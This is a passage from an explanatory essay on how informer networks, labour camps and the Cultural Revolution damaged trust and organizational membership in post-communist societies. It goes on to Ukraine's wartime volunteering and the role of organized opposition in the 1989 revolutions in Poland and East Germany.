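The figures come from the 2019 paper, and Malfetano lists the same estimates for the final version. *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a press summary from the Mannheim research institute ZEW, mistakenly says that people from heavily watched counties spent five more days a month unemployed. The correct figure is about five days a year, or 1.4 percent of the year.

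The effect on any one person's trust is small, but it comes from only 14 more informers per 10,000 people, and the whole network was much larger. Lichter and colleagues estimate that removing the Stasi would have been equivalent to a cut of 2.84 standard deviations in informer density. If the effect grows in proportion to informer density, the whole network lowered trust in strangers by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. By the same reasoning, the Stasi could account for up to about half of the gap in economic performance between East and West Germany.

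That extrapolation needs caution because even the least watched county had 12 operative informers per 10,000 people, so researchers could not observe an East German county without any. Siegloch himself told ZEW that the Stasi alone could not explain the differences between East and West, and mentioned the Treuhand, the agency that privatized East Germany's state firms, as another likely cause.

Less education probably explains part of the loss of income. An increase of one standard deviation in informers reduced people's education by 0.28 years on average. The Stasi kept some critics out of university, but the reduction was, if anything, larger for people aged 16 to 29 in 1989, who still had time to study after reunification. Lichter and colleagues infer that people who trusted less also invested less in their own education. This inference is weaker than the rest of their argument because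 they had no separate instrument for trust.

### Does the damage fade?

The damage was already visible in 1990, when counties with more informers had lower turnout in the first free elections. Citizens could not read their Stasi files until 1992, so shock at their contents cannot have been the main cause. The effects on income and unemployment appeared only in the mid-1990s, perhaps because mistrust gradually became a handicap in a market economy.

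Some of the gaps narrowed in the 2000s, but the economic gaps were still detectable at the end of the decade. By 2005 the survey had lost more than half its original respondents, mostly to retirement or death, so the later estimates are less precise. The respondents' children, born from 1974 onwards, generally showed smaller effects. But Malfetano notes that the effects on reciprocity and political engagement remained large when the children were included.

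The children had spent only part of their lives under the regime, so they may have had less exposure to it. The survey included too few people born after 1989 to show whether parents pass mistrust on to children who never lived with the Stasi.

The 2019 version of the study followed individuals and found that informers made no significant difference to whether people moved away. The first version had found that counties with more informers lost more of their population after reunification, according to IZA, the labour economics institute that published it.

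The University of Mannheim's data archive lists the study's replication files, which other researchers could use to start checking the result. No independent replication appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and the result still rests on one team's analysis of one survey. The team also warns against applying it directly to electronic surveillance, which it expects to do less harm to trust among acquaintances.

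### Living near Stalin's camps

The East German figures describe the damage done by a quiet form of control. Soviet labour camps belonged to the period of terror, and about 20 million people passed through them. *Stalin and the origins of mistrust* (Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko, 2022) compares the 2016 survey answers of 16,415 people in ten former Soviet republics and Mongolia by how far they lived from the nearest of 474 former camps, most of which had closed by 1960.

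Researchers expected more mistrust near the camps because local people had seen the punishment up close. Prisoners often worked beside free labourers, and perhaps a third to a half of those released settled nearby, since the authorities restricted where they could live and often failed to give them train tickets home.

Among people living within 10 kilometres of a former camp, 16.7 percent completely distrusted others, compared with 14.2 percent of those further away. On a five-point scale, average trust differed by 0.11 points. The effect disappeared beyond about 50 kilometres. People near the camps were also less likely to vote, to belong to a political party, or to see friends and relatives at least once a month. But they were just as likely to be active in a charity or other civic group, and to sign a petition or go to a demonstration.

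They had less trust in their neighbours, the police, the courts and local government, but there was no detectable difference in their trust in family, foreigners, people they were meeting for the first time, banks, trade unions or religious organizations. This pattern fits a memory of denunciation, because the Soviet police relied on neighbours to report on one another. One woman recalled her father showing the children how to listen to the family next door through a glass held against the wall, after which they too were afraid of their neighbours.

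Nikolova and colleagues also considered whether local people had simply feared the inmates, some of whom were violent criminals. Such fear would probably have made residents wary of strangers and grateful to the police, but they were neither.

The main weakness is that the Soviet government often put camps in areas with railways and relatively educated populations, rather than placing them at random. Nikolova and colleagues argue that people in these areas were probably more trusting to begin with, which would make their estimate of the camps' effect too low. However, no surveys of trust exist from before the camps. They also assigned respondents to imaginary camps 10,000 times, and only 4.6 percent of these trials produced a significant effect, about what chance would give. This makes a statistical fluke unlikely, but towns near camps might still have differed from other towns in unrecorded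 ways.

### Denunciation in public

During China's Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), people attacked one another openly, unlike East German informers, who worked in secret. Mao Zedong, the Communist Party's chairman, urged students and workers to rebel against officials and root out "class enemies." *Is There Hope after Despair?* (Tani, Cheng and Torgler, 2023) cites estimates of 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths, though other estimates go as high as 7 million. In the first few years, those who mistreated others were mostly their victims' former colleagues, subordinates or neighbours, and sometimes their relatives, according to a VoxEU column reposted on Naked Capitalism as *The impact of within group conflict on trust and trustworthiness* (2019).

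*Political movement and trust formation* (Bai and Wu, 2020) combines the number of deaths in each county, taken from local histories, with a 2012 national survey. Psychologists think people form their general level of trust between the ages of 8 and 22. Someone born in 1956 was in that age range for the whole Cultural Revolution, while someone born in 1940 was already past it. If the violence damaged trust, the difference in trust between people like these should be larger in counties where more people died.

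Bai and Wu compared a county with fairly heavy violence (the 75th percentile) with one with fairly light violence (the 25th). Among people exposed for all 11 years, the heavier violence lowered the share who said most people can be trusted by 5.4 percentage points, compared with a survey average of 54.5 percent. The effect was largest for people with "bad" class origins, such as the children of landlords, who had been the most likely targets. It disappeared when Bai and Wu substituted other age ranges or decades. Their results would be misleading if something else had affected young people more in violent counties, but they accounted for several possibilities, including the economic reforms that began in 1978.

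Tani and colleagues also found lasting effects in a separate survey from 2008. Survivors from counties with more deaths trusted friends and relatives more, but co-workers and people from their own town less, a pattern close to atomization.

Persecution in imperial China seems to have had similar effects on organizations. Between 1660 and 1788, the government prosecuted people it suspected of holding or writing subversive ideas. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, the economists Melanie Xue and Mark Koyama estimate that these cases reduced the number of charitable organizations in the affected areas by more than a third in the following decades. They also link the persecutions to lower trust and political engagement there today, though this link is less secure because two centuries of war and revolution intervened. The fall in charities matters here because the other studies mostly measure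 attitudes.

### When violence brings people together

Studies of war often find the reverse. A 2016 review by Michal Bauer and others, quoted by Tani and colleagues, combined 16 studies of people exposed to war and found that exposure moderately increased cooperation on average. People who had lived through violence also tended to join more local groups and take on more leadership roles, both of which a society needs to rebuild.

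After nearly three decades of civil war in Burundi, villagers who had been exposed to violence behaved more generously towards their neighbours. In Nepal, communities that had suffered more deaths in the civil war were more cohesive afterwards. Nikolova and colleagues report that victims of the conflict in Tajikistan became less trusting but took a greater part in community life. Trust and organization can therefore move in opposite directions, and a survey that measured only trust would make such a community look weaker than it was.

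People can also learn how to resist by living under repression. In *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, Evgeny Finkel (2015) compared Jewish resistance groups in the ghettos of Minsk, Kraków and Białystok during the Holocaust. He argued that sustained armed resistance depends on practical skills, which people learn under selective repression, when the police pursue particular activists and some of them survive. People learn far less under indiscriminate repression, because being careful does not protect anyone.

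Finkel was explaining armed resistance, which takes different skills from running a waterworks, but his argument still implies that the kind of repression matters. The Stasi's pursuit of particular dissidents might have left more experienced organizers than the mass arrests of 1937 did, as long as the dissidents stayed in the country and out of prison.

Hostility to a regime does not always lead to action, however. Nikolova and colleagues cite research that found that Chinese people who grew up where the Cultural Revolution was more violent trusted political leaders less and were more critical of the regime, but were also less likely to protest.

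### Betrayal or attack?

War and repression may have different effects on trust because of who does the harm. Villagers have good reason to rely on one another when an outside army attacks them, and good reason to stop when a neighbour informs on them.

Stalin's rule allows a rough test of the idea that repression leaves more mistrust when people blame one another for it. In 1944 his government deported the Crimean Tatars as a people, so they knew who had attacked them and had little cause to blame one another. In 2014 the descendants of those who had suffered most were more politically active than other Tatars and more supportive of Tatar leaders, according to a study that Nikolova and colleagues cite. People near the labour camps, who associated arrest with denunciation, came to distrust their neighbours in particular. The contrast fits this idea, although the Tatars also had a shared identity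 that a mixed Soviet town lacked.

The Chinese evidence is harder to fit. Bai and Wu found that fighting between rival factions damaged trust more than official campaigns against "class enemies" did, although the campaigns rewarded people for exposing members of their own community and so should have done more damage. The factions did divide schools and factories, and their members may have felt betrayed by classmates and workmates. But if that counts as betrayal, so does much of the violence in a civil war, and cooperation rose in Burundi and Nepal, which both had civil wars.

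Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Many of the war studies measured how people treated others in experiments or how much they took part in their communities, often fairly soon after the fighting. The studies of repression mostly used surveys taken decades later. Where researchers measured both trust and participation, as in Tajikistan and near the Soviet camps, trust fell but membership of local groups did not.

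Whether people can organize after the violence may also matter. People recovering from a war often have urgent reasons to organize and are often free to do so. East Germans who suspected a colleague of informing could not form a victims' association, or even discuss the matter safely, until the regime fell. Betrayal by acquaintances seems to explain well whom people distrust, but it may not by itself explain why the distrust lasts. Decades without a chance to test their suspicions, or to learn by working with others that most people are reliable, could do as much harm as the betrayal itself.

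The studies of informers, camps and the Cultural Revolution all compare people who suffered more with people in the same country who suffered less, so they miss any damage that everyone shared. If forty years of compulsory meetings made people in every East German county equally reluctant to join organizations, comparing the counties would not reveal it. Detecting such damage requires comparing whole countries, as the surveys of membership in organizations do.

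## Why do people in post-communist countries join fewer organizations?

Researchers usually compare countries by counting how many organizations people belong to. Between 1995 and 1997 the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, recorded whether people belonged to any of nine kinds of organization: religious bodies, sports clubs, cultural groups, unions, political parties, environmental groups, professional associations, charities and any other kind. Howard used the answers to compare 31 countries that were democracies or becoming democracies, grouped by the kind of regime they had before.

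| Previous regime | Countries | Average memberships per person |
|---|---|---|
| Older democracies | 8, including Sweden, Japan and West Germany | 2.39 |
| Post-authoritarian | 10, including Spain, Chile and South Korea | 1.82 |
| Post-communist | 13 | 0.91 |
| Post-communist, Central and Eastern Europe only | 8 | 1.09 |
| Post-communist, former Soviet Union only | 5 | 0.61 |

People in older democracies held an average of about 2.4 organizational memberships each, compared with about 0.6 in the former Soviet countries. Post-communist countries had lower membership than older democracies in every kind of organization except unions. Bulgaria scored even lower than the former Soviet average. After Howard accounted for other differences between countries and individuals, the previous regime was still by far the strongest predictor of membership.

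Membership in post-authoritarian countries was much closer to that in the older democracies, which suggests that dictatorship alone does not discourage people from joining. But every country in the sample with a totalitarian or post-totalitarian past since 1945 had been communist, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compulsory organizations from the effects of other things these countries shared, such as chronic shortages or the economic slump of the 1990s. Poland, which seemed the most likely exception because of its Solidarity movement, is not in the sample.

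### Why people stayed away

Howard's main explanation is that compulsory membership taught people to dislike organizations. A 46-year-old East German secretary remembered deciding after 1989, "I'm not joining anything ever again," and said many in her family felt the same. A 45-year-old man in St Petersburg thought of an organization as something that imposes obligations. He said organizations might be completely different now, but he still did not want to join one.

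Howard also points to the private circles of friends formed under communism. Shops filled up after 1989, so people relied less on friends for favours, but the circles remained. In many Western countries, people join a choir or a hiking club partly to meet others. Howard thinks many people in post-communist countries feel their social lives are already full.

Others did not join because they were disappointed with what followed communism. Most people had felt some excitement between 1989 and 1991. Many later felt cheated by the new system, although few wanted the old one back. The activists who had helped bring about the change were the most disappointed, so organizations lost some of the people best able to run them.

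The interviews illustrate these explanations, but they cannot show how much each one matters. Howard does not present the list as definitive. The three causes are also hard to separate in practice, because the same man may be disappointed, have good friends and have bad memories of the youth league, any of which could keep him from joining.

Howard did not expect weak civil society to bring down these democracies. People who avoid organizations get little practice in running them and have less influence over laws. But anyone trying to build a mass movement against democracy would face the same reluctance to join.

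### Years under communism

Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2013), in *Associated with the Past?*, tested these explanations on a much larger scale. They assembled 157 surveys taken between 1990 and 2009, 57 from 24 post-communist countries and 100 from 42 other countries. The questions changed over time, so their main tests use only the waves of 1990–92 and 1999–2002, with about 124,000 respondents. The other waves gave comparable results.

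The count of memberships excludes unions. Post-communist countries had more union members than other countries in the early 1990s, mainly because state firms had enrolled their workers automatically, but that lead disappeared within a decade.

Part of the remaining gap comes from ordinary differences between populations. The table shows how the gap shrinks as the comparison accounts for more of these differences. The percentages come from converting the coefficients in Pop-Eleches and Tucker's models into expected numbers of memberships.

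| What the comparison takes into account | Shortfall in memberships in post-communist countries |
|---|---|
| Year of the survey only | 59 percent |
| Also education, age, national income, inequality and main religion | 50 percent |
| Also how often people attend religious services | 40 percent |
| Also growth, inflation and unemployment | 35 percent |

Religion explains part of the gap because churchgoers join more organizations of all kinds, and communist governments discouraged churchgoing for decades. But some of this effect is nearly circular, since regular churchgoers are likely to report belonging to a religious organization. When religious organizations are excluded from the count, attendance explains only about 10 percent of the remaining gap.

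The economic slump of the 1990s explains a little more of the gap in membership. The quality of a country's democracy explains almost none of it, which counts against the idea that people would have joined if the law had let them.

Pop-Eleches and Tucker found little support for Howard's argument about friendship. The World Values Survey does not ask about social networks, so they looked for people who called their friends very important but thought one could not be too careful with people in general. These people were slightly less likely to join organizations, but taking them into account left the gap between post-communist and other countries almost unchanged. A direct question about networks might produce a different result.

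People's experience of communism mattered more. Among people in post-communist countries, each additional year under communism was associated with about 2 percent fewer memberships, after allowing for age, education and the state of the economy. Over forty years, that would add up to a loss of more than half. The shortfall in memberships was also largest in the republics that had been Soviet since before the Second World War, where communism lasted about seventy years instead of forty-five.

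Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that each year a person lived under communism between the ages of 6 and 17 reduced later membership in organizations by about 2.5 percent. They could not detect a reliable effect of years lived under communism as an adult. Children entered the official youth organizations in primary school and learned at school what belonging to an organization meant. One of the two scholars remembers teachers in 1980s Romania announcing that everybody had to turn up on Sunday for "voluntary work."

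In post-communist countries, people who had finished secondary school joined only slightly more organizations than people who had not, while elsewhere they joined many more. As a result, the gap in membership between post-communist and other countries was almost twice as large for people with secondary schooling as for people with primary schooling or none.

The effect also depended on the kind of communist regime. Living under a post-totalitarian regime, with its dull routines and milder repression, had by far the largest effect, with each year reducing memberships by more than 3 percent. Years under Stalinist rule had no detectable effect. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that Stalinist campaigns mobilized some young people in earnest and left them with a habit of taking part, while later regimes bored people without giving them that habit.

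They caution that this finding needs more scrutiny. People who had gone to school under Stalin were already past fifty by 2000, so it is hard to separate the effect of the regime from that of age. If the finding holds, terror and routine compulsion did different kinds of harm. The studies of Soviet camps and of the Cultural Revolution linked terror to lower trust, but people living near the camps were as active in civic groups as anyone else. Routine compulsion seems to have made people less inclined to join organizations.

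### Would the gap close by itself?

If living through communism caused the gap, it should shrink as new generations replace the old. Pop-Eleches and Tucker concluded that they had "no reason to expect it to persist beyond current generations." By 2026, nearly everyone under 40 in the region had started school after communist rule ended.

The gap in membership may be slow to close. It did not narrow during the 1990s, and older people can pass their suspicions on to younger ones. People in Italy, Austria and West Germany, which had fascist regimes before 1945, still belonged to fewer organizations half a century later than people in other democracies.

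Howard also expected change to be slow, and thought that foreign donors were making it slower. Western money paid for many of the new organizations, so their leaders often answered to funders abroad instead of recruiting members. Some of these groups also implied that people had lived wrongly under communism, which was unlikely to win over those who were proud of having coped. Howard wanted governments and donors to reward groups for gaining members instead of for good mission statements and websites.

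### Was communism to blame?

One rival explanation is that these countries had few associations to begin with. The political scientist Robert Putnam, who studied civic life in Italy, argued in 1993 that many of them had weak civic traditions before communism, and warned that "Palermo may represent the future of Moscow." The Russian Empire had about 10,000 private societies, which was few for a population of well over 150 million.

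Comparing East and West Germans helps separate the effect of communism from older differences, because they lived in one country until 1945. Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that East Germans still had about 27 percent fewer memberships than West Germans, so communism itself seems to have reduced membership. But this gap was much smaller than the one between post-communist countries and the rest of the world, so older differences in culture and institutions may explain part of that larger gap. The comparison is also imperfect because West Germans had lived under Nazi rule.

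Other kinds of dictatorship also reduced membership. *Civil society and the legacies of dictatorship* (Bernhard and Karakoc, 2007) compared how different regimes affected both membership and protest. Using its classification of regimes, Pop-Eleches and Tucker estimated that, compared with democracies without a recent dictatorship, membership was about 38 percent lower in countries with an authoritarian past, 31 percent lower in the three formerly fascist countries and 68 percent lower in post-communist ones.

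They also found that democracy between the world wars explained very little of the difference between Eastern Europe and the older Soviet republics. Within Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, however, countries that had been more democratic before communism later had higher membership. Earlier traditions probably help to explain why some post-communist countries recovered better than others, but they do not account for the regional gap. A country's interwar constitution is also only a rough guide to how many clubs it had.

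Another explanation is the way communism ended. In several countries, opposition leaders negotiated the change with the old rulers and then took jobs in the new governments and parties, which left popular movements without leaders. Austerity then drove the movements' members back into private life.

This may well have happened, but the pattern across countries does not fit it closely. Hungary negotiated its transition and Romania had a violent one, yet Howard found both towards the upper end of the post-communist range. Bulgaria also negotiated and came near the bottom. Spain, Brazil and Uruguay also negotiated their way out of dictatorship, and their post-authoritarian group averaged twice as many memberships as the post-communist countries. Similarly, Pop-Eleches said in ZOiS's *The effects of living through communism*, an interview about the pair's 2017 book, that economies and transitions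 differed greatly across the region but people's attitudes to democracy, markets and welfare were much alike, which points to the experience they had in common.

### Counting organizations instead of members

Some scholars doubt that civil society in the region is weak. Foa and Ekiert (2017), in *The weakness of postcommunist civil society reassessed*, argue that membership surveys miss most of what citizens do. In Poland, the number of registered non-governmental organizations grew by 400 percent between 1989 and 1994, while membership measured by surveys stayed flat. Poles later registered about 4,000 new organizations a year. In Central Europe and the Baltics, membership of international non-governmental organizations rose from 5.5 to 57.8 per 100,000 people between 1990 and 2003, more than twice the rate in southern Europe.

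A registered organization may not be active, however. Ukraine had about 107,000 registered non-governmental organizations and 33,000 charities in April 2025, according to *Civil Society in Ukraine During Wartime, 2022–2025* (2025), a study by ISAR Ednannia, a Ukrainian foundation that supports such groups. But 89 percent of the non-governmental organizations and 77 percent of the charities had not filed an annual financial report for 2024, and the foundation concluded that many exist only on paper. Poland's registers may be more accurate, but five times as many registered organizations does not necessarily mean five times as much activity.

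Foa and Ekiert's stronger evidence comes from testing which measures of civil society predict democracy. They used ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties from 2 (full dictatorship) to 14 (full democracy). For the period from 1989 to 2005, they tested whether conditions in a country predicted its score ten years later. Their models accounted for the country's earlier score, income, ethnic and religious diversity, and region, and for whether it joined the European Union.

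Among countries moving away from dictatorship, more participation in petitions, boycotts and demonstrations predicted more democracy a decade later. An increase of one standard deviation in participation was associated with a gain of 0.7 points in democracy. Newspaper reading combined with interest in politics had a similar effect, and links to international organizations had a smaller one. Membership in voluntary organizations did not predict democracy in these countries. Across all countries, including established democracies and lasting dictatorships, membership predicted democracy when tested alone, but not when tested together with the other measures.

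Among former communist countries, protest was again the best predictor of later democracy, at 1.1 to 1.3 points. Membership in organizations had a negative relationship with later democracy. The membership result is fragile because it is statistically significant only by a loose standard and rests on fewer than 70 observations, but it gives no support to the idea that countries where more people joined organizations were more likely to stay democratic.

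In the models of countries leaving dictatorship, joining the European Union was associated with a gain of about three points, far more than protest or any other measure of civil society. Part of that gain reflects progress countries had made before joining, since the Union admits only democracies. Protest may also have been more common where governments were already becoming less repressive, and controlling for the earlier score may not fully correct for this.

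For rebuilding, the more important limit is the outcome these models measure. A crowd that forces a minister to resign helps keep a country democratic, but it may go home that evening. Keeping a waterworks running takes people who will come back the next day, and counts of registered groups or protesters provide little evidence of whether people will do that.

Foa and Ekiert are more convincing on differences within the region. Their measures show a divide between Central Europe, which largely stayed democratic, and most of the former Soviet Union, which did not. Howard saw the same divide but considered it minor compared with the gap between the region and other parts of the world.

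### What later surveys found

The figures Howard used are now about thirty years old. Foa and Ekiert report newer ones, up to the 2010–14 wave of the World Values Survey, for the average share of people who were active members of each of eight kinds of organization. These figures count only active members, so they cannot be compared with Howard's.

| Place | Late 1990s | 2005–08 | 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
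| Slovenia | 4.5 percent | 8.4 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Eastern Germany | 7.8 percent | 5.1 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Poland | No figure | 4.5 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Romania | 5.8 percent | 2.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Ukraine | 1.5 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Russia | 2.3 percent | 2.4 percent | 1.4 percent |

Membership rose in Slovenia, fell in Russia, and rose and then fell back in Ukraine, so these numbers do not show a general recovery. Sports clubs, cultural groups and, outside Romania, religious organizations recovered fastest. This makes sense if people had resented the politics in their leisure activities more than the activities themselves.

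More recent research deals mostly with attitudes. In *Do Populists in Power or the Economy Impact Civic Culture?*, Ivanov (2025) finds that political apathy is growing in Central and Eastern Europe and that income is the most consistent influence on people's civic attitudes. That fits Howard's view that people need a decent standard of living before they can spare time and money for a club. It also suggests that younger people will not necessarily join organizations just because they never had to attend compulsory meetings.

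### Ukraine's volunteers

Ukrainians organized on a large scale in 2014 and on a far larger one in 2022, although few of them belonged to organizations. Ukraine had one of the three lowest membership rates in the survey that Howard used, and Howard thought a significant increase unlikely. According to polls cited in *Civil society and sense of community in Ukraine* (Zarembo and Martin, 2023), about 90 percent of Ukrainians belonged to no civic organization in 2019, and only 4 percent were active in one by autumn 2021.

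The first wave began with the Maidan protests of 2013–14, which drove President Viktor Yanukovych from office. About one Ukrainian in five took part, according to KHPG's *One in Five Ukrainians took part in EuroMaidan* (2014). When war broke out in the eastern Donbas region in spring 2014, the army was short of almost everything. Volunteers bought equipment for soldiers, nursed the wounded and found help for people who had fled. Estimates of their number depend heavily on what counts as volunteering. The United Nations estimated that 75,000 people were working in 750 volunteer groups. A Defence Ministry coordinator cited by Hurska-Kowalczyk counted only 14,500 volunteers, but also at least 1.5 million people who had helped the army one or more times.

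*Wartime Civilian Mobilization* reports Nataliia Stepaniuk's 2015 interviews with 95 volunteers in Kharkiv, Dnipro and Odesa, cities in the south and east of Ukraine that scholars had considered especially passive. The volunteers were knitting camouflage nets, packing supplies and helping in hospitals. About 90 percent had not taken part in any association or community project before the war. Only about a third had joined the Maidan protests, and more than a third had taken no interest in them.

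These volunteers had other experience to draw on. About a third ran small or medium-sized businesses, including a legal consultancy, a travel agency and a market trading firm. These owners had money, flexible hours and customers they could ask for help. Most of the leaders were between 30 and 40, so they had grown up in the chaos of the 1990s, when people needed improvisation and good contacts to make a living. They had blamed those years for keeping them out of public life, but they had also learned then how to find supplies quickly.

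Earlier research had led scholars to expect wartime volunteer groups to grow out of existing membership organizations with the government's support, as they had in the United States. Ukraine had few such organizations, and its government was struggling to cope. Volunteers there instead began with friends, business contacts and people they had met at the protests.

Stepaniuk looked for active volunteers and did not interview people who stayed at home, so the interviews cannot show how typical the volunteers were. One survey found that 2.5 percent of Ukrainians had volunteered to help the army or the injured, and 0.7 percent to help displaced people. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of Ukrainians who volunteered in any way rose only from 10 percent in 2010 to 14 percent after the protests. The share who gave money rose much faster, more than quadrupling in 2014.

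Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 produced a much broader response. Zarembo and Martin cite surveys in which 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainians engaged in some form of civic resistance. Restaurants cooked for soldiers and displaced people, private schools taught any child online for free, and a parcel company carried supplies.

Ukrinform's *Over 70% of Ukrainians engaged in volunteering efforts since war-start* reports a poll in which 71 percent of respondents had helped the army or people affected by the war. Almost half of those had only given money, while about 37 percent of respondents had given practical help. Interfax-Ukraine's *About 50% of Ukrainians engaged in volunteering* (2023) reports that 49 percent said they were volunteering by June 2023, though only 6 percent did so permanently.

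Zarembo and Martin conclude that Ukraine has a "dormant" civil society, which becomes active when people feel responsible for their community and inactive when the danger passes. They define civil society as any voluntary action with a civic purpose, even by one person acting alone. A woman who sends money to a battalion is part of civil society under that definition but not under Schmitter's, which requires people to join a group that can deliberate and act. The broader definition captures real generosity, but it also makes a society of isolated donors look organized.

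Many Ukrainians did form groups. About 6,300 new charities registered in 2022, nearly eight times as many as the year before. Registrations of new non-governmental organizations fell to 2,800, the fewest since 2015, and then recovered. ISAR Ednannia surveyed 1,201 active groups in 2025 and found that 73 percent had no paid staff. Half of them consisted of ten volunteers or fewer, and their most common work was helping the army and veterans.

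Even so, the old suspicion of formal organizations persisted. In early 2025, 80 percent of Ukrainians trusted volunteers, but only 61 percent trusted non-governmental organizations. The gap stayed at about 20 points from 2021 to 2025, through the worst of the war. Howard's interviewees would probably have understood how someone who dislikes the idea of an organization may still trust a neighbour who drives a van to the front.

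Ukraine's case weakens the claim that a society needs existing membership organizations before it can act together, but it does not show that a society can do so without other kinds of ties. Ukrainians had been free to trade, travel and form groups for more than twenty years before 2014, and by 2022 they also had eight years of experience with volunteering. People who had just emerged from totalitarian rule would have had far less practice in working together.

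Ukrainians also faced an invasion, and outside threats tend to unite people, whereas denunciation divides them. Their government was badly stretched but did not collapse, so volunteers supplemented the army, hospitals and local councils and did not have to replace them.

Volunteering in Ukraine has declined since the first years of the invasion. In an online survey of August 2022, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), activists described motives that lead people to step in when they are most needed and step back afterwards. Ukrainians surveyed in late 2025 for GivingTuesday Ukraine's *Charity Survey* (2026) thought charity had become somewhat less common since the early peak, though they still rated it 6.7 out of 10 for how widespread it was. Donors have also become more careful. According to Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, 56 percent will not give to an organization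 if they doubt that it is open about money.

In a March survey by the pollster Rating Group (2026), about 80 percent of young Ukrainians, who never lived under communism, said they trust civic and volunteer associations, but 48 percent had not taken part in any during the past year. That is still well below the 90 percent of all Ukrainians who belonged to no organization in 2019, although the newer survey also counts school and student councils.

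Recovery, unlike emergency relief, requires people to agree on plans and keep officials honest for years. Butkovska (2026), in *Civil Society in Ukraine*, cites a 2022 study in which 80 percent of the groups surveyed reported major improvements in working with local and regional authorities, but only 25 percent reported them with national authorities. The gap has since widened. Lutsevych and Barbieri (2026), in *Why a ‘whole-of-society’ model is essential for Ukraine’s recovery*, report that cooperation on recovery has improved locally over four years but that national organizations now rate it lower than before. They blame the lack of a champion in central government, too little contact with citizens over recovery plans, and a war that keeps many people in the military.

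## How did people overthrow these regimes in 1989, and did prior organization matter?

In the second half of 1989, communist parties lost their grip on power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, and large numbers of people died only in Romania. This is surprising, because people who avoid organizations and suspect their neighbours should find it hard to bring down a government. The economist Timur Kuran (1991) notes in *Now out of Never* that Arendt thought their isolation would block any revolt against communism.

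Poland, East Germany and Romania had very different amounts of independent organization. Poles had a mass union movement and a strong Church; East Germans had small dissident groups, many of which met in Protestant churches; and Romanians had almost nothing. All three regimes fell within about six months of one another, so people did not need much organization to topple one, though organization had more effect on who governed next.

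### Poland's ten-year head start

Solidarity grew out of a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk in August 1980. Within about a year it had close to ten million members in a country of 36 million. In December 1981 the government declared martial law and interned thousands of activists. It later banned the union, but members went on printing newspapers, collecting dues and meeting in parish halls.

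The Catholic Church gave them shelter. It had also brought Poles together in public before Solidarity existed, when John Paul II, the Polish pope, drew enormous crowds on his 1979 visit. He returned in 1983 and 1987. A New York Review of Books essay on the literature about 1989 lists these visits among the competing explanations for the revolutions.

In 1988 Solidarity led a series of strikes that The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes as crippling. The government agreed to talks, which ran from February to April 1989. The resulting deal legalized the union and opened 35 percent of lower house seats, and every seat in a new senate, to free competition.

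Solidarity then had two months to campaign for a national election. Most voters had never heard of its candidates, so nearly all the candidates used posters showing themselves with Lech Wałęsa, the electrician who led the union. In June they won all the seats open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the senate. By the end of August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic editor who had advised the Gdańsk strikers in 1980, was prime minister.

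At each step, Solidarity could supply people whom others already trusted, first as negotiators who could promise that a strike would end, then as candidates, and then as ministers. The communist government also had its own reasons to bargain. The economy was failing, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that he would not send troops. Solidarity could not have won such an election in 1981, however many members it had.

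The movement also did not make Poles especially likely to join organizations. In the later surveys that Foa and Ekiert report, Poles were slightly less likely than eastern Germans to be active in them.

### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

The East German opposition was tiny by comparison, and Stasi informers reported on it. But according to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched past armed police who had orders to stop them but let them through. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened.

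In autumn 1990 researchers surveyed a representative sample of Leipzig's population about these events. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, used the survey to compare the roles of opposition groups and of friends and other personal contacts. A longer study of the same survey, Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, draws on 1,300 respondents and finds that political discontent, more than economic discontent, brought people onto the streets.

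Members of opposition groups were much more likely than others to have protested in some way that autumn, but only slightly more likely to have joined the demonstrations. Most demonstrators in what Opp called a "revolution without revolutionaries" came because a friend, relative or colleague persuaded them, or because they had decided on their own to go and knew where.

The political scientist Laurence McFalls surveyed just over 200 randomly chosen East Germans and found that 45 percent had demonstrated at least once, but only 5.5 percent belonged to an opposition group. Even if every member had demonstrated, members would have made up only about one in eight demonstrators.

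The groups were also slow. The Leipzig leaders of New Forum, the best known of them, met with leaders of other groups on 24 September and scheduled their next meeting for 22 October. By then Erich Honecker, who had led the country for 18 years, had already lost power. A New Forum member in the northern town of Schwerin remembered hearing that workers at a local machine factory would march on Monday whatever his group did.

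Some opposition leaders did not want the crowds. In early October, Rainer Eppelmann, a leader of the group Democratic Awakening, asked people to stay away from demonstrations. Others hoped to negotiate reforms quietly and worried that the marches would alarm the security forces.

Gareth Dale's *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’* takes its title from a demonstrator in Greifswald who compared the opposition groups to raisins that sit on top of a risen loaf and boast of what they have done. Dale accepts that the groups did not organize the great marches, but he thinks Opp and colleagues go too far in calling the marches spontaneous.

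His main evidence is the history of the meeting place. The Leipzig marches grew out of Monday "peace prayers" at the St Nicholas Church. A Stasi general complained that the prayers no longer needed organizing, because people went out of habit. Activists and a few radical pastors had spent most of the 1980s building that habit. They used the prayers to voice criticism, kept going despite death threats, and resisted when church leaders gave in to pressure and cancelled the prayers in 1988. In early 1989 people who had applied to emigrate began using the prayers to protest. Opposition activists then pushed to make the protests about changing the country rather than leaving it.

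Elsewhere the activists were more directly involved. In one researcher's record of protests across East Germany in 1989, political groups organized the great majority until October.

New Forum's founders printed their home addresses on their leaflets. Strangers queued on the stairs of one Berlin flat until half past two in the morning, and many wanted to know how to start a group. A railway worker in Frankfurt an der Oder wrote that he had been looking for a contact address for weeks. Such people were willing to act and had some friends to act with, but knew of nobody outside their own circle who was organizing.

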